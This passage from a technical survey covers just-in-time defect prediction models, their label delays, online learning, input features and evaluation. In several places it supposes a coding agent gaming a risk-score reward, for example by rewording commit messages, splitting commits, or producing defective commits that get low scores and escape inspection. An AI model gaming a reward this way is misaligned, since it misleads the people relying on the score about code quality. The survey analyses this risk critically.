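Song and Minku therefore recommend a default wait of 15 days for monitoring, though it isn't the best choice for every project. In Nova, where the input features were fairly stable, 90 days gave the most reliable estimates. A project's typical delay didn't predict its best wait, and the study didn't test waits above 90 days. The ranking of competing models mostly stayed the same, so a team can usually tell which of two models is better even when it can't tell exactly how good either is.

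Researchers usually measure accuracy retrospectively. They collect a project's history on a single date and label every commit using everything known by then. On the same 13 projects, retrospective estimates were always within 3 percentage points of the true accuracy, with a median error below 1 point, and the choice of waiting time made no significant difference.

These results differ from Song and Minku's for two reasons. First, in a retrospective study, only the newest commits have a waiting time as short as W. Older ones have had months or years for their defects to surface, so a 15-day wait left about 30% of defective commits labeled clean, compared with about half in live monitoring. Second, staleness nearly disappears, because researchers can check each commit against the prediction the model made on the day. A longer wait only removes the last few weeks from an average over thousands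 of commits.

Late labels are therefore a weak reason to distrust published accuracy figures. Errors in SZZ may be a better reason, and neither comparison measures them, because both treat SZZ's eventual labels as correct. But a company that used risk scores to reward a coding agent would depend on live monitoring, because it would need to know whether the scores were accurate for the agent's current commits.

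### Updating the model as labels arrive

Online learning updates a model with each new label instead of retraining it from scratch. Cabral and colleagues tested several online methods, all using decision trees that can grow one example at a time. In oversampling online bagging (OOB), a group of these trees votes on each commit. When a new label arrives, each tree trains on that commit k times, where k is a random number with mean λ. For the more common class, λ is 1. For the rarer class, λ is the current ratio of the common class to the rarer one. If 20% of recently labeled commits are defect-inducing, λ is 4 for a defect-inducing commit, and the two classes have about equal weight in training.

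The ratio has to be current. OOB updates its estimate after every label, giving the old value a weight of 99% and the new label 1%. A version that fixed the ratio after the first 500 labels had a G-mean up to 70% lower than OOB's, with the largest drop in Tomcat. Another version fixed the ratio and also held back every defect-inducing label until the waiting time was over, as an earlier method had done. In Fabric8, it caught almost no defect-inducing commits, with recall on them 99.8% lower than OOB's.

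Equal weight in training doesn't guarantee balanced predictions. Cabral and colleagues' method, oversampling rate boosting (ORB), also tracks the share of recent commits that the model flags. ORB gives extra weight to defect-inducing examples when the model flags too few commits, and to clean examples when it flags too many. In Camel, this reduced the average gap between the two recalls from 25 percentage points to 17. But the gap stayed above 20 points in half of the projects, and accuracy still fluctuated widely over time.

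Cabral and Minku let the model respond to drift before any labels arrive. Their method, prediction-based sampling adjustment (PBSA), sets a target for the share of commits that the model flags. In one example the target is 40%, with a tolerated range of 32% to 52%. If the share stays above this range, PBSA trains the model on recent unlabeled commits as if they were clean, on the assumption that the model is applying an outdated rule. If the share stays below the range, it retrains the model on known defect-inducing commits. The flagging rate could serve as a warning because the collapses in Camel and Tomcat both began with a sudden rise in flagged commits. PBSA gave steadier accuracy than the earlier methods in all ten projects, without lowering the average.

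The assumption behind PBSA is risky, though, because a rise in flagged commits can also mean that developers have started to write worse code. PBSA would still train the model to stop flagging that code, and nobody could tell from the labels that this was a mistake until months later. This would be a serious failure for a score used as a reward, because the score should detect sudden changes in the quality of an agent's code.

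### Discounting doubtful clean labels

Another approach is to wait only a short time for labels and correct for the noise this causes. Song, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A novel data stream learning approach to tackle one-sided label noise*, estimate how much to trust each clean label. Their method, ODaSC, groups similar past commits into clusters and counts the defect-inducing and clean examples in each. If a new commit is labeled clean but resembles many defect-inducing ones, ODaSC assigns its label low confidence.

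ODaSC then adjusts how often each tree trains on the example by multiplying OOB's λ by e^(α − δ), where α is the confidence in the label, between 0 and 1, and δ is a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9. With δ at 0.8, λ is multiplied by 1.22 for a label with a confidence of 1 and by 0.61 for a label with a confidence of 0.3.

With a 15-day wait, ODaSC had a higher G-mean than OOB in 13 of 14 projects. It improved by catching more defects, but it also raised more false alarms. In Tomcat, where it helped most, recall on defect-inducing commits rose from 32% to 55%, while the share of clean commits wrongly flagged rose from 15% to 29%. At those rates, an agent trained on ODaSC's score would lose reward for clean commits about twice as often as one trained on OOB's.

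Song and colleagues also tried a version that used the final labels to discard every example wrongly labelled clean. No real team could do this, but it shows roughly how much perfect correction would help. Its G-mean ranged from 0.46 to 0.70 across the projects, and ODaSC did about equally well. Even without these wrong labels, then, the models would remain mediocre, so most of their errors must have some other cause.

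### Asking people for labels sooner

All of these methods assume that nobody inspects a commit when the model flags it. Song, Minku and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, object that the purpose of a JIT model is to get flagged commits inspected. In their method, HumLa, the developer who wrote a flagged commit inspects it, and the developer's verdict is used immediately as the label. Commits predicted to be clean still wait the usual time for a label. On data from 14 projects, HumLa improved accuracy significantly, as long as the inspectors were accurate enough and checked enough of the flagged commits. A variant that sends people only the commits the model is most confident about cut the inspection work by about half without losing accuracy.

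Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop online just-in-time software defect prediction*, went through HumLa's code and found four features that a real team could not reproduce:

- It measured accuracy against the final labels, which nobody has at the time.
- It scaled the input features of each commit using the project's whole history, including commits from the future.
- It assumed that inspection takes no time.
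- It ran the same learning algorithm repeatedly to get enough results for its statistical tests, which doesn't work for algorithms without a random element or for monitoring in real time.

When Liu and colleagues replicated HumLa under practical conditions, its measured performance differed significantly from the published figures. In their corrected set-up, which covered ten projects, human labels still improved accuracy, even when inspection took as long as waiting for a fix, because the human labels were better.

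That last result depends on how accurate the inspectors are. Both teams used the recorded histories of open-source projects, so they had to simulate the inspections, and Liu and colleagues assume the inspectors judge reliably. Under HumLa, a review like the one that approved the billing commit would have led to the commit being wrongly labelled clean within a day.

Inspection also provides earlier labels only for flagged commits. If the model gives a defective commit a low score, nobody inspects it, and its label arrives as late as before. An agent that had learned to get low scores would produce mostly such commits, so the team would have the fewest early human labels for the code where it most needed to check the score.

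## How does a model turn a commit into a risk score?

How an agent could lower its risk score depends on the model's inputs. The oldest JIT models use about a dozen numbers from the project's history and don't process the code. Some of the newest use the text of the commit.

### Fourteen metrics

In 2013, Kamei and colleagues described each commit with 14 metrics, which researchers still use as a standard set. A script can compute all of them from the version history as soon as the commit arrives.

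| Dimension | Metric | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | NS | Number of subsystems (top-level directories) changed |
| | ND | Number of directories changed |
| | NF | Number of files changed |
| | Entropy | How evenly the changed lines spread across the files |
| Size | LA | Lines added |
| | LD | Lines deleted |
| | LT | Lines in the files before the commit |
| Purpose | FIX | Whether the commit fixes a defect |
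| History | NDEV | Number of developers who had changed these files before |
| | AGE | Average time since the last change to each file |
| | NUC | Number of different commits that last changed these files |
| Experience | EXP | Number of earlier commits by the author |
| | REXP | The same, with more weight on recent commits |
| | SEXP | Number of earlier commits by the author to the same subsystems |

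Each metric has a rationale. For example, a scattered change forces the developer to keep track of more places, and earlier studies had found more defects in files that many people had worked on. FIX is included because repairs often introduce new defects. A script sets its value by searching the commit message for defect numbers and words such as "bug", "fix" and "patch", so a developer can change the value by wording the message differently.

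REXP adds up a developer's earlier commits, weighting each by 1/(1 + its age in years). A developer with three commits this year, four last year and three the year before has a REXP of 3/1 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 6.

Entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is file k's share of the changed lines. Suppose a commit changes 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the entropy is 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.43 = 1.46 bits. The maximum for three files is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so dividing by it gives a normalized entropy of about 0.92. An even split of 20 lines per file would give 1, and a commit with nearly all of its changed lines in one file would score close to 0.

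### Scoring the billing commit by hand

Kamei and colleagues combined the metrics with logistic regression. The model multiplies each input x by a coefficient b, adds up the results, and converts the sum z into a score s between 0 and 1:

```
z = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + ... + bn·xn
s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Training chooses the coefficients that make the known labels most probable. It does this by minimizing the sum of a penalty for each commit, which is −ln(s) if the commit induced a defect and −ln(1 − s) if it was clean, where s is the commit's score. For a defect-inducing commit, the penalty is 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and 4.6 at a score of 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized most.

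The table scores the invented billing commit of 3 March with five of the metrics. The coefficients are illustrative, but their signs match a common pattern in the open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied. Each input except FIX is ln(1 + value).

| Input | Value | x | Coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 1 | −2.0 | −2.00 |
| NF | 3 files | 1.39 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| LA | 40 lines | 3.71 | 0.4 | 1.49 |
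| FIX | No | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| AGE | 20 days | 3.04 | −0.2 | −0.61 |
| EXP | 150 commits | 5.02 | −0.1 | −0.50 |
| Sum z | | | | −0.79 |

The score is 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or 0.31. Kamei and colleagues classified a commit as defect-inducing if it scored above 0.5, so this one would count as clean. If all 40 lines had been in one file, the score would have been 0.23. If the message had contained the word "fix", the score would have been 0.43. The coefficient for "fix" is 0.5, which multiplies the odds, s / (1 − s), by e^0.5, or 1.65.

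Suppose the developer had written line 8 correctly, with `max(left, 1)` in place of `left`. The commit would still have added 40 lines to three files, and its score would still have been 0.31. The two versions have identical inputs, so no choice of coefficients can give them different scores.

### Preparing the training data

The logarithms in the table reduce skew. Most commits are small, but a few are very large and would dominate the fit without a transformation. On a log scale, going from 10 to 20 added lines counts about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

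Several metrics also measure nearly the same thing. EXP and REXP, for instance, had a rank correlation of at least 0.91 in every project. When two inputs rise and fall together, many ways of dividing the weight between them fit the data about equally well, so their coefficients become unstable. Kamei and colleagues therefore dropped ND and REXP. They also divided LA and LD by LT, and LT and NUC by NF, but the worked example omits these divisions for simplicity. An automatic procedure then removed any input that didn't improve the model.

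Finally, they deleted clean commits at random from the training data until the two classes were equal in size. Otherwise, the model could have done well in training by labeling almost everything clean.

Balancing the data raises the scores. If one commit in five is defect-inducing, the real data contain four clean commits for each defective one and the balanced data contain only one, so the model's odds are about four times too high. A score of 0.31 then corresponds to a real probability of about 10%, and a score of 0.5 to the base rate of 20%. The order of the commits stays the same, so a team that only wants to know which to review first can use the scores as they are. A team that uses the score as a reward would have to correct it if the reward should be proportional to the chance of a defect.

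Researchers have since added many other metrics. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) lists measures of code review, such as the number of reviewers and comments, and proposes 33 new metrics. Some describe the commit's place in a larger piece of work, such as how many lines the pull request has added so far. Others count changes in the syntax tree, which represents a program as nested nodes such as functions, conditions and expressions. This measures size more finely, since inserting one function call into a long line counts as a few new nodes instead of a whole line deleted and another added. The review metrics are less suited to use as an early reward because they don't exist until people have reviewed the commit.

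Companies can also use records that open-source projects lack. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a logistic regression at Meta that predicts production incidents instead of defects in general. Its inputs include whether a file or folder has been involved in an earlier incident, whether a critical service uses the file, and whether the commit's author created it. Engineers chose around a dozen predictors from almost 100, preferring those that developers could understand and act on, though this may have made the model less accurate.

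### Learning from the words in a commit

Two commits with the same metrics can behave differently when the program runs. For this reason, *DeepJIT*, by Hoang, Dam and colleagues, proposes a neural network that takes the commit message and the added and deleted lines as input instead of hand-designed metrics.

DeepJIT represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. Small filters slide along each line of code, a few words at a time, and respond to particular patterns. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, and these responses form a vector for the line. A second set of filters slides over the line vectors to produce a vector for the file. The network joins the file vectors to a vector for the commit message, and its last layers turn the result into a score. Training adjusts all these parts together using the defect labels, so the filters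 learn to respond to patterns that help predict those labels.

Before the network receives a commit, DeepJIT replaces every number with one placeholder and every word that occurs fewer than three times in the training commits with another. It also cuts long files to a fixed length. In the billing code, `max(left, 1)` and `max(left, 0)` would become the same input, although only the first prevents the crash.

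DeepJIT can learn only from labeled commits. Hoang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *CC2Vec*, gave a network a task that needs no defect labels, which was to predict the words in the first line of the commit message from the code change. It builds a vector for each line from its words, for each hunk (a block of neighboring changes) from its lines, and for each file from its hunks. At each level the vector is a weighted sum, and the network learns the weights, a technique known as attention. For a line whose words have vectors h₁, h₂ and so on, the calculation is:

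```
weight of word k = exp(u_k · c) / (sum of exp(u_j · c) over all words j)
line vector      = sum of (weight of word k) × h_k
```

The vector u_k is a transformed version of h_k, and c is a single learned vector that the network applies to every line. Words whose u_k aligns with c get more weight. CC2Vec does this separately for the removed and added code, then compares the two results in several ways. The output is a vector that represents the change, which another model can use to predict defects. *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2021) diagrams a combination of the two models in which the CC2Vec vector is joined to DeepJIT's message and code vectors just before the final layers.

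This approach relies on commit messages, but developers often write poor ones or none at all. *CCBERT* (2023) learns from the code change alone. Its input marks what happened to each token instead of listing whole lines as deleted or added. For the August fix to the billing code, it would mark only the tokens that wrap `left` in `max( , 1)`.

Some methods use simpler models instead of larger networks. JITLine trains a random forest on the usual metrics and the tokens in the diff (the list of added and deleted lines). A random forest is a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random sample of the data and then vote. JITLine can learn that commits containing a particular function name tend to be risky, but because it ignores the order of the tokens, it can't learn that dividing before checking for zero is worse than dividing afterwards. LApredict is simpler still and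 fits a logistic regression to a single metric, the number of lines added.

### Starting from a pretrained code model

A project may have only a few thousand labeled commits, too few for a network to learn a programming language from. Pretraining addresses this by first training the network on large amounts of unlabeled code. In *Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction via Bi-modal Change Representation Learning*, Jiang, Shen and Gu (2024) started with CodeBERT, a network pretrained on code, and trained it further on commits using two tasks. In the first, they hid 15% of the tokens and trained the network to restore them. In the second, they sometimes replaced the commit message with one from another commit and trained the network to detect the swap. For example, code that closes a server connection after an error might be paired with a message about updating the documentation.

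Jiang and colleagues then trained the network on defect labels, using its vector together with the 14 metrics. They compared results by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The hypothetical model with 40% precision and 60% recall, for example, has an F1 of 0.48. Without either exercise, the network had an F1 of 0.431. Restoring hidden tokens alone raised it to 0.452, detecting swapped messages alone lowered it to 0.397, and alternating the two raised it to 0.478. Detecting swapped messages therefore helped only in combination with restoring hidden tokens. They think this is because the network had to adapt to code changes before it could learn anything from the messages.

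The network accepts at most 512 tokens, including the commit message. A commit of a few dozen lines can reach this limit, and the network doesn't receive any tokens beyond it.

### Adding the rest of the project

All of these models take the changed lines as input, and perhaps some statistics about the files, but not how the rest of the program uses them. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commit that moves a file to another folder without changing its contents. The commit looks harmless, but the program no longer builds because an untouched file still refers to the old location. A compiler would catch this particular mistake, so the example illustrates the missing information better than it shows a need for prediction.

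Keshavarz (2022) had earlier trained a graph neural network, JITGNN, on the syntax trees of the changed programs and data about the commit. The model had the same AUC as JITLine, which ignores the structure of the code.

KG-Commit instead maintains one graph of the whole project and updates it with every commit. The graph has three layers:

- The core layer connects commits to their authors, the files they changed and the issues they mention, and connects files that import one another.
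- The syntax layer holds a syntax tree for each file and records which parts each commit added, removed, updated or moved.
- The text layer connects commits to the terms in their messages and changed lines, and connects terms that often occur together.

Each term in the text layer starts with a risk estimate of (d + 5r) / (n + 5), where n is the number of past commits containing the term, d is how many of those were labelled defect-inducing, and r is the project's overall defect rate. If r is 29%, a term that appeared in 20 commits, 10 of them defect-inducing, starts at 0.46, and a new term starts at 0.29. Each term's estimate then moves towards those of the terms connected to it.

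KG-Commit scores a commit using the labels of past commits that share files, terms or other connections with it. One method uses only close neighbors. Another uses random walks through the graph that keep returning to the new commit, so it also gives weight to more distant commits. A logistic regression combines these results with the text estimates and with facts about files that import, or are imported by, the changed files.

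With the same two graph methods throughout, adding the syntax trees to the core layer made little difference, while adding the text layer raised the median macro-F1 across 11 projects from 0.55 to 0.64. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for defect-inducing commits and the F1 for clean ones. Much of the system's benefit therefore came from words and their past association with defects. The test also assumed a short delay, with labels available after 50 further commits, which may take only days in a busy project. In practice, the neighbors' labels would usually be older and less complete.

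Processing a commit takes about 1.33 seconds on an ordinary processor, almost all of it spent updating the graph. The simpler models take around 8 milliseconds. The delay would be negligible for a human team, but training an agent could require scoring thousands of attempts that nobody will merge, and each would need its own temporary version of the graph.

### A language model that outputs one token

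Large language models generate text one token at a time, so they need some adaptation to score commits. Abreu and colleagues considered prompting a model for a risk score but rejected the idea because the model would have to write the number digit by digit, with no consistent scale across commits. Diffs are also so long that they left little room in the prompt for worked examples.

Their solution, iDiffLlama, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They built it in three steps:

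1. They started from Code Llama, a public language model for code, and continued its pretraining on Meta's internal code and past diffs. This taught it how a diff's title, summary and test plan relate to the changes in the code.
2. They took diffs whose outcomes were known, put special markers around each one, and appended a 1 if it had caused a production incident and a 0 if it had not. They then trained the model to generate that last token.
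3. To score a new diff, they give the model the diff without a label. Instead of letting it write an answer, they read out the probabilities it assigns to "0" and "1" as the next token.

If the model gives "0" a probability of 0.90 and "1" a probability of 0.08, the score could be 0.08 / (0.90 + 0.08), or about 0.08. A language model computes these probabilities from raw numbers called logits, one for each possible token. Writing L₀ and L₁ for the logits of the two labels, the same score is:

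```
s = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(L1 − L0)))
```

This is the logistic formula with L₁ − L₀ in place of z. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last layer, so the final step amounts to a logistic regression on thousands of learned inputs instead of 14 chosen ones.

iDiffLlama takes as input the commit's title, test plan and changed code, including filenames. It receives no separate data on the author's experience or the files' incident history, although it may have learned to associate certain filenames with risk. In principle it could distinguish the faulty billing commit from the corrected one, because their text differs. But the title and test plan also affect the score, so rewording them can change the score without changing the program.

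Incidents are so rare that the training data again needed rebalancing. Only 1,981 of 855,282 training diffs (0.23%) had caused one, so Abreu and colleagues resampled the data until one in six had. As before, this inflates the odds, here about 86-fold, so a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real probability of around 1%. Meta uses the scores to rank diffs, and the inflation doesn't change the ranking.

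Abreu and colleagues also tried leaving the language model unchanged and training a small classifier on the numbers from its last layer. This did worse than Meta's logistic regression, while the fully trained iDiffLlama did better. iDiffLlama also did better than a 34-billion-parameter model that had the same training on incident labels but no pretraining on diffs, so learning how code changes apparently mattered more than size.

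*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, still used the iDiffLlama design in 2026. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that uses the larger Llama3-70B but computes its score the same way, from the logits of a single 0 or 1.

Developers wanted to know why the model had flagged their diffs, but a language model doesn't have a short list of coefficients they could inspect. The 2026 team used the model's attention weights to highlight the two hunks that appeared to have the most influence. In 54% of cases, these hunks contained the lines that experts blamed for an outage, while making up 26% of the changed lines on average. That is roughly twice as good as highlighting lines at random, but the team doesn't claim that attention reveals how the model arrived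 at its score.

### A language model that only measures

Amazon's Prime Video used a language model in a more limited role. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 measure each commit and a conventional classifier make the prediction. They wanted to replace blanket freezes on new code during live sports broadcasts without using data about individual developers.

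The study describes each commit with 28 features in three groups. Code-level features measure the code's structure, such as its length, nesting depth and number of methods. Change-level features include the lines added and deleted. Qualitative features are the type of change, which Claude also determines, and counts of style violations from conventional checkers. The main classifier is XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

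The Prime Video labels came from incident reports that identified the commit at fault, giving 149 risky commits and 2,831 safe ones. The second data set was a sample of 22,300 commits from ApacheJIT, a public collection with SZZ-based labels. In both data sets, 5% of the commits were risky. The table lists precision, recall and F1 in that order.

| Method | Prime Video | ApacheJIT |
|---|---|---|
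| XGBoost on the 28 features | 0.926 / 0.788 / 0.846 | 0.689 / 0.875 / 0.771 |
| Random forest on the 28 features | 0.811 / 0.830 / 0.815 | 0.603 / 0.978 / 0.746 |
| Logistic regression | 0.116 / 0.199 / 0.145 | 0.124 / 0.218 / 0.158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked directly with six examples | 0.157 / 0.779 / 0.261 | 0.127 / 0.872 / 0.222 |

When asked directly, Claude found most of the risky commits but raised more than five false alarms for each one it found. Both Claude models in the study date from 2025, so a current model might do better. Unlike iDiffLlama, neither was trained on incident labels.

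The XGBoost results are surprisingly good, but there are reasons to doubt them. Kurup and colleagues split the commits at random, so the classifier could train on commits made after the ones it was tested on. They collected 100 faulty code reviews but ended up with 149 risky commits, which suggests that some commits came from the same review and may have been divided between the training and test sets. They chose the risky commits from the 40 packages with the most incidents and don't report whether the safe commits came from the same packages. If not, the classifier could have succeeded partly by recognizing the package.

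The measurements were also approximate. On 60 samples, Claude's values correlated at 0.73 with those from scripts, though many of the features are simple counts that a script can get exactly right. Kurup and colleagues accepted this because one prompt works for Java, Kotlin and TypeScript, while the scripts needed a separate version for each language.

Removing the code-level features lowered F1 on the Prime Video data from 0.846 to 0.781, the largest drop from removing any single group of features. Without the change-level features, F1 was 0.848. An agent could therefore gain little from this model by splitting its work into smaller commits. But many of the code-level features describe the whole file, so a faulty patch and a sound patch to the same file could get nearly the same score.

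## How well do risk scores predict defects, and what do they rely on?

A model that only counts added lines scores a defect-inducing commit higher than a clean commit from the same open-source project about 75% of the time. The most accurate method in a 2026 comparison did so about 81% of the time. Years of work on richer inputs have produced a modest improvement over using commit size alone.

### The 2013 baseline

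On average across six open-source and five commercial projects, Kamei and colleagues' logistic regression classified 68% of commits correctly and caught 64% of the defect-inducing ones, with a precision of 34%. These figures come from ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the commits at random into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. Random division tends to overstate a model's performance.

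Precision depended heavily on how common defects were. In the commercial project C-5, where only about 2.5% of commits were defect-inducing, precision was very low, although still more than 20% better than flagging commits at random. Precision also depended on how researchers defined a defect. An earlier study counted 29.9% of its Mozilla commits as defect-inducing, but Kamei and colleagues counted 5%, partly because they required a matching bug report for each fix. Their precision on Mozilla was much lower as a result.

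The model typically missed defective commits that touched few files or were not themselves bug fixes. This is unsurprising, since touching many files and fixing a bug both raised the risk score in most of the open-source projects.

The coefficients of some inputs changed sign from project to project. More author experience raised the estimated risk in two open-source projects and one commercial one, and lowered it in three other open-source projects. Kamei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that experienced developers tend to get the harder parts of the code, which may explain this. If so, the coefficient for experience partly measures how a team assigns its work, and there is little reason to expect it to carry over to another team.

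### Why precision collapses when defects are rare

Let r be the recall, f the share of clean commits that the model wrongly flags, and π the share of all commits that are defect-inducing. Then:

```
precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))
```

In the open-source projects, about 20% of commits introduced defects, and the model had 67% recall and 37% precision. These figures imply that it flagged 28.5% of the clean commits (its false-alarm rate). The table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to 10,000 commits at two defect rates.

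| Defect rate | Defective commits flagged | Clean commits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,340 of 2,000 | 2,280 of 8,000 | 37% |
| 2% | 134 of 200 | 2,793 of 9,800 | 4.6% |

The model separates the two classes equally well in both rows. A flag multiplies the odds of a defect by r/f, here 2.35, whatever the starting odds. Odds of 1 to 4 become about 0.59 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 become only about 0.05 to 1.

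Precision on one project is therefore a poor guide to precision on another with a different defect rate. If a coding agent introduced defects in 2% of its commits, and this model kept the same true and false positive rates, more than 95% of the commits it flagged would be clean.

### Counting the cost of review

Recall and precision count every commit equally, although a 1,000-line commit takes much longer to review than a 50-line one. Suppose a reviewer has time for 1,000 changed lines. One commit has 1,000 lines and an 80% chance of containing a defect, and twenty others have 50 lines each and a 20% chance each. If the reviewer starts with the commit most likely to be defective, the large one takes all the available time and yields 0.8 defective commits on average, while the twenty small ones would have yielded 4.

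Effort-aware evaluation measures how well risk scores predict defects. It sets a review budget, usually 20% of all changed lines, and counts the defect-inducing commits a reviewer would reach within it by following the model's ranking. Reviewing in random order would reach 20% of them.

| Ranking | Open-source projects | Commercial projects |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20% | 20% |
| By predicted probability | 5% | 8% |
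| By the effort-aware model | 28% | 43% |

Ranking commits by probability alone did much worse than chance, because it put the largest commits first. For the effort-aware model, Kamei and colleagues divided each label by the number of changed lines and fitted a linear regression to the result. They left the counts of added and deleted lines out of the inputs, because those counts make up the effort. Across all eleven projects, this model found 35% of the defect-inducing commits within the budget.

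The gain varied by project. In the best case, a commercial project, the model found half of the defective commits with a fifth of the effort. In Mozilla, it did worse than chance at every effort level tested. Changing the prediction target also changed what counted as risky. In the commercial projects, touching more files raised the predicted chance of a defect but lowered the predicted number of defective commits per line.

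Bludau and Pretschner (2024), in *Rethinking Effort Awareness*, argue that evaluations of this kind overstate how useful the models are because they ignore the order in which commits arrive. A team reviews commits as they come in and can't sort years of them before starting. Bludau and Pretschner instead measure how much review a team could skip while still reviewing 95% of the defective commits. On average, the models they tested correctly identified 46% of the clean commits as safe to skip, which saved 20% of the avoidable effort. The gap between 46% and 20% suggests that the skipped commits were mostly small.

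If 20% of commits were defective, and 46% of the clean commits and 5% of the defective ones were skipped, only 2.6% of the skipped commits would be defective. So a very low score can be fairly good evidence that a commit is clean, at least for commits like those in the training data.

### Rankings that need no labels

In 2016, Yang and colleagues reported that sorting commits by a single metric, without training, beat supervised models at effort-aware prediction. They tried twelve of the standard metrics and always put the lowest values first. In *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017), Fu and Menzies reran the experiment on the six open-source projects from the 2013 study. They trained the supervised models on two months of commits, left a two-month gap, and tested them on the next two months.

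Two simple ways of ordering commits for review still found more defective commits than Kamei's effort-aware regression. With 20% of the effort, reviewing commits to the smallest files first found 43% of the defective commits, starting with the most recently changed files found 41%, and the regression found 32%.

Fu and Menzies nevertheless rejected the conclusion that labels are unnecessary. Yang and colleagues had pooled their results across projects. Within individual projects, about half of the twelve rankings found fewer defects than the best supervised model, and a team without labels couldn't know which rankings to avoid. Fu and Menzies therefore built OneWay, which uses labeled commits only to choose one metric and then sorts commits by that metric. OneWay found 42% of the defective commits, almost as many as the best ranking chosen with hindsight.

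Its precision was a different matter. The table compares OneWay with a random forest, both at 20% of the effort.

| Project | Defect rate | OneWay recall | OneWay precision | Random forest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugzilla | 36% | 36% | 39% | 59% |
| Eclipse Platform | 14% | 41% | 11% | 38% |
| Mozilla | 5% | 33% | 4% | 27% |
| Eclipse JDT | 14% | 42% | 12% | 31% |
| Columba | 31% | 56% | 25% | 50% |
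| PostgreSQL | 25% | 44% | 23% | 69% |

OneWay's precision is close to the defect rate in every project, and usually a little below it, so the commits it ranks first are no more likely to be defective than commits picked at random. It finds many defects because those commits take little effort to review. Judging by these figures, a reviewer would get through roughly half of all commits while reading a fifth of the changed lines.

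That ranking is a reasonable way to prioritize code review, but it would make a useless reward because a commit's place in it is almost unrelated to whether the commit is defective. The random forest found fewer defects for the same effort, but in Mozilla, the commits it flagged were about five times as likely to be defective as the average commit.

### How much do richer models add to size?

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues introduced LApredict, the logistic regression on lines added, in *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2021). They gathered commits from 2011 to 2020 in a wider set of projects than earlier studies of neural models had used, including the code-review tool Gerrit and the programming language Go. They found that this one-input model could match far more complex ones.

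Hesamolhokama and colleagues reran LApredict in 2026 alongside their graph-based system, KG-Commit. They used 78,206 commits from eleven Apache projects; 29% of the commits were defect-inducing according to SZZ-based labels. Each model scored the commits in chronological order.

| Model | Inputs | AUC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Commit | Graph of the project, with text and past labels | 0.809 | 0.704 |
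| JITLine | 12 metrics and code tokens | 0.792 | 0.674 |
| Random forest | 12 metrics | 0.774 | 0.649 |
| Gradient boosting | 12 metrics | 0.768 | 0.636 |
| LApredict | Lines added | 0.750 | 0.637 |
| DeepJIT | Commit message and changed code | 0.720 | 0.618 |
| Logistic regression | 12 metrics | 0.716 | 0.579 |

LApredict, which uses only the number of added lines, achieves about four fifths of KG-Commit's improvement over the 0.5 AUC of random guessing. It also beat DeepJIT, a neural network that takes the code itself as input. KG-Commit's lead over JITLine was statistically significant for macro-F1 but not for AUC. KG-Commit's AUC ranged from 0.72 in Spark, where LApredict did better, to 0.87 in Kafka.

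KG-Commit also found 65% of the defective commits with 20% of the review effort, compared with 63% for JITLine. The 65% isn't directly comparable with the 35% reported in 2013, because the projects are different. Hesamolhokama and colleagues didn't report what a simple smallest-first ranking would have found, so it is hard to tell how much of the 65% is due to the model.

Commit size predicts the labels partly because large commits give a programmer more chances to make a mistake. *TraceJIT*, by Morita, Kashiwa and colleagues, points to another reason: large commits also have more lines for later fixes to touch. Suppose every line has a 0.1% chance that a later fix edits it for some unrelated reason. SZZ would then label about 1% of flawless 10-line commits and 39% of flawless 500-line commits as defective. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the size effect arises this way, which matters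 a great deal if the risk score is used as a reward.

A better input would help most with small commits. Morita and colleagues give the example of changing `i--` to `i++`, which edits one line but makes the program run code in a different class. They ran each project's tests before and after every commit and counted the lines that started or stopped executing, including lines the commit hadn't edited. In two Java projects, adding these counts to the usual metrics raised AUC by up to 5.9% and precision by up to 44.8%. Against a stronger existing model, the gains were 1.3% and 23.6%. Two projects is a small sample, but the approach does measure some of the program's behavior.

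### How a random split lets a model learn from the future

Suppose the developer who made the invented billing commit of 3 March had made a second commit to the refund code two days later, and the August fix had rewritten lines from both. A random split might put the second commit and its label in the training data and the first commit in the test data. The model could then learn that refund code from early March was defective, and use this when scoring the first commit. A real model scoring that commit on 3 March could not have learned this, because neither the second commit nor its label existed yet.

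Hesamolhokama and colleagues measured the effect by testing three models in three ways. A time-ordered split trains a model on earlier commits and tests it on a later block without updating it. Online testing also follows time order but updates the model as labels arrive. Each cell gives macro-F1, then AUC.

| Model | Random split | Time-ordered split | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.655 / 0.754 | 0.542 / 0.706 | 0.579 / 0.716 |
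| Gradient boosting | 0.720 / 0.810 | 0.583 / 0.747 | 0.636 / 0.768 |
| LApredict | 0.667 / 0.769 | 0.596 / 0.775 | 0.637 / 0.750 |

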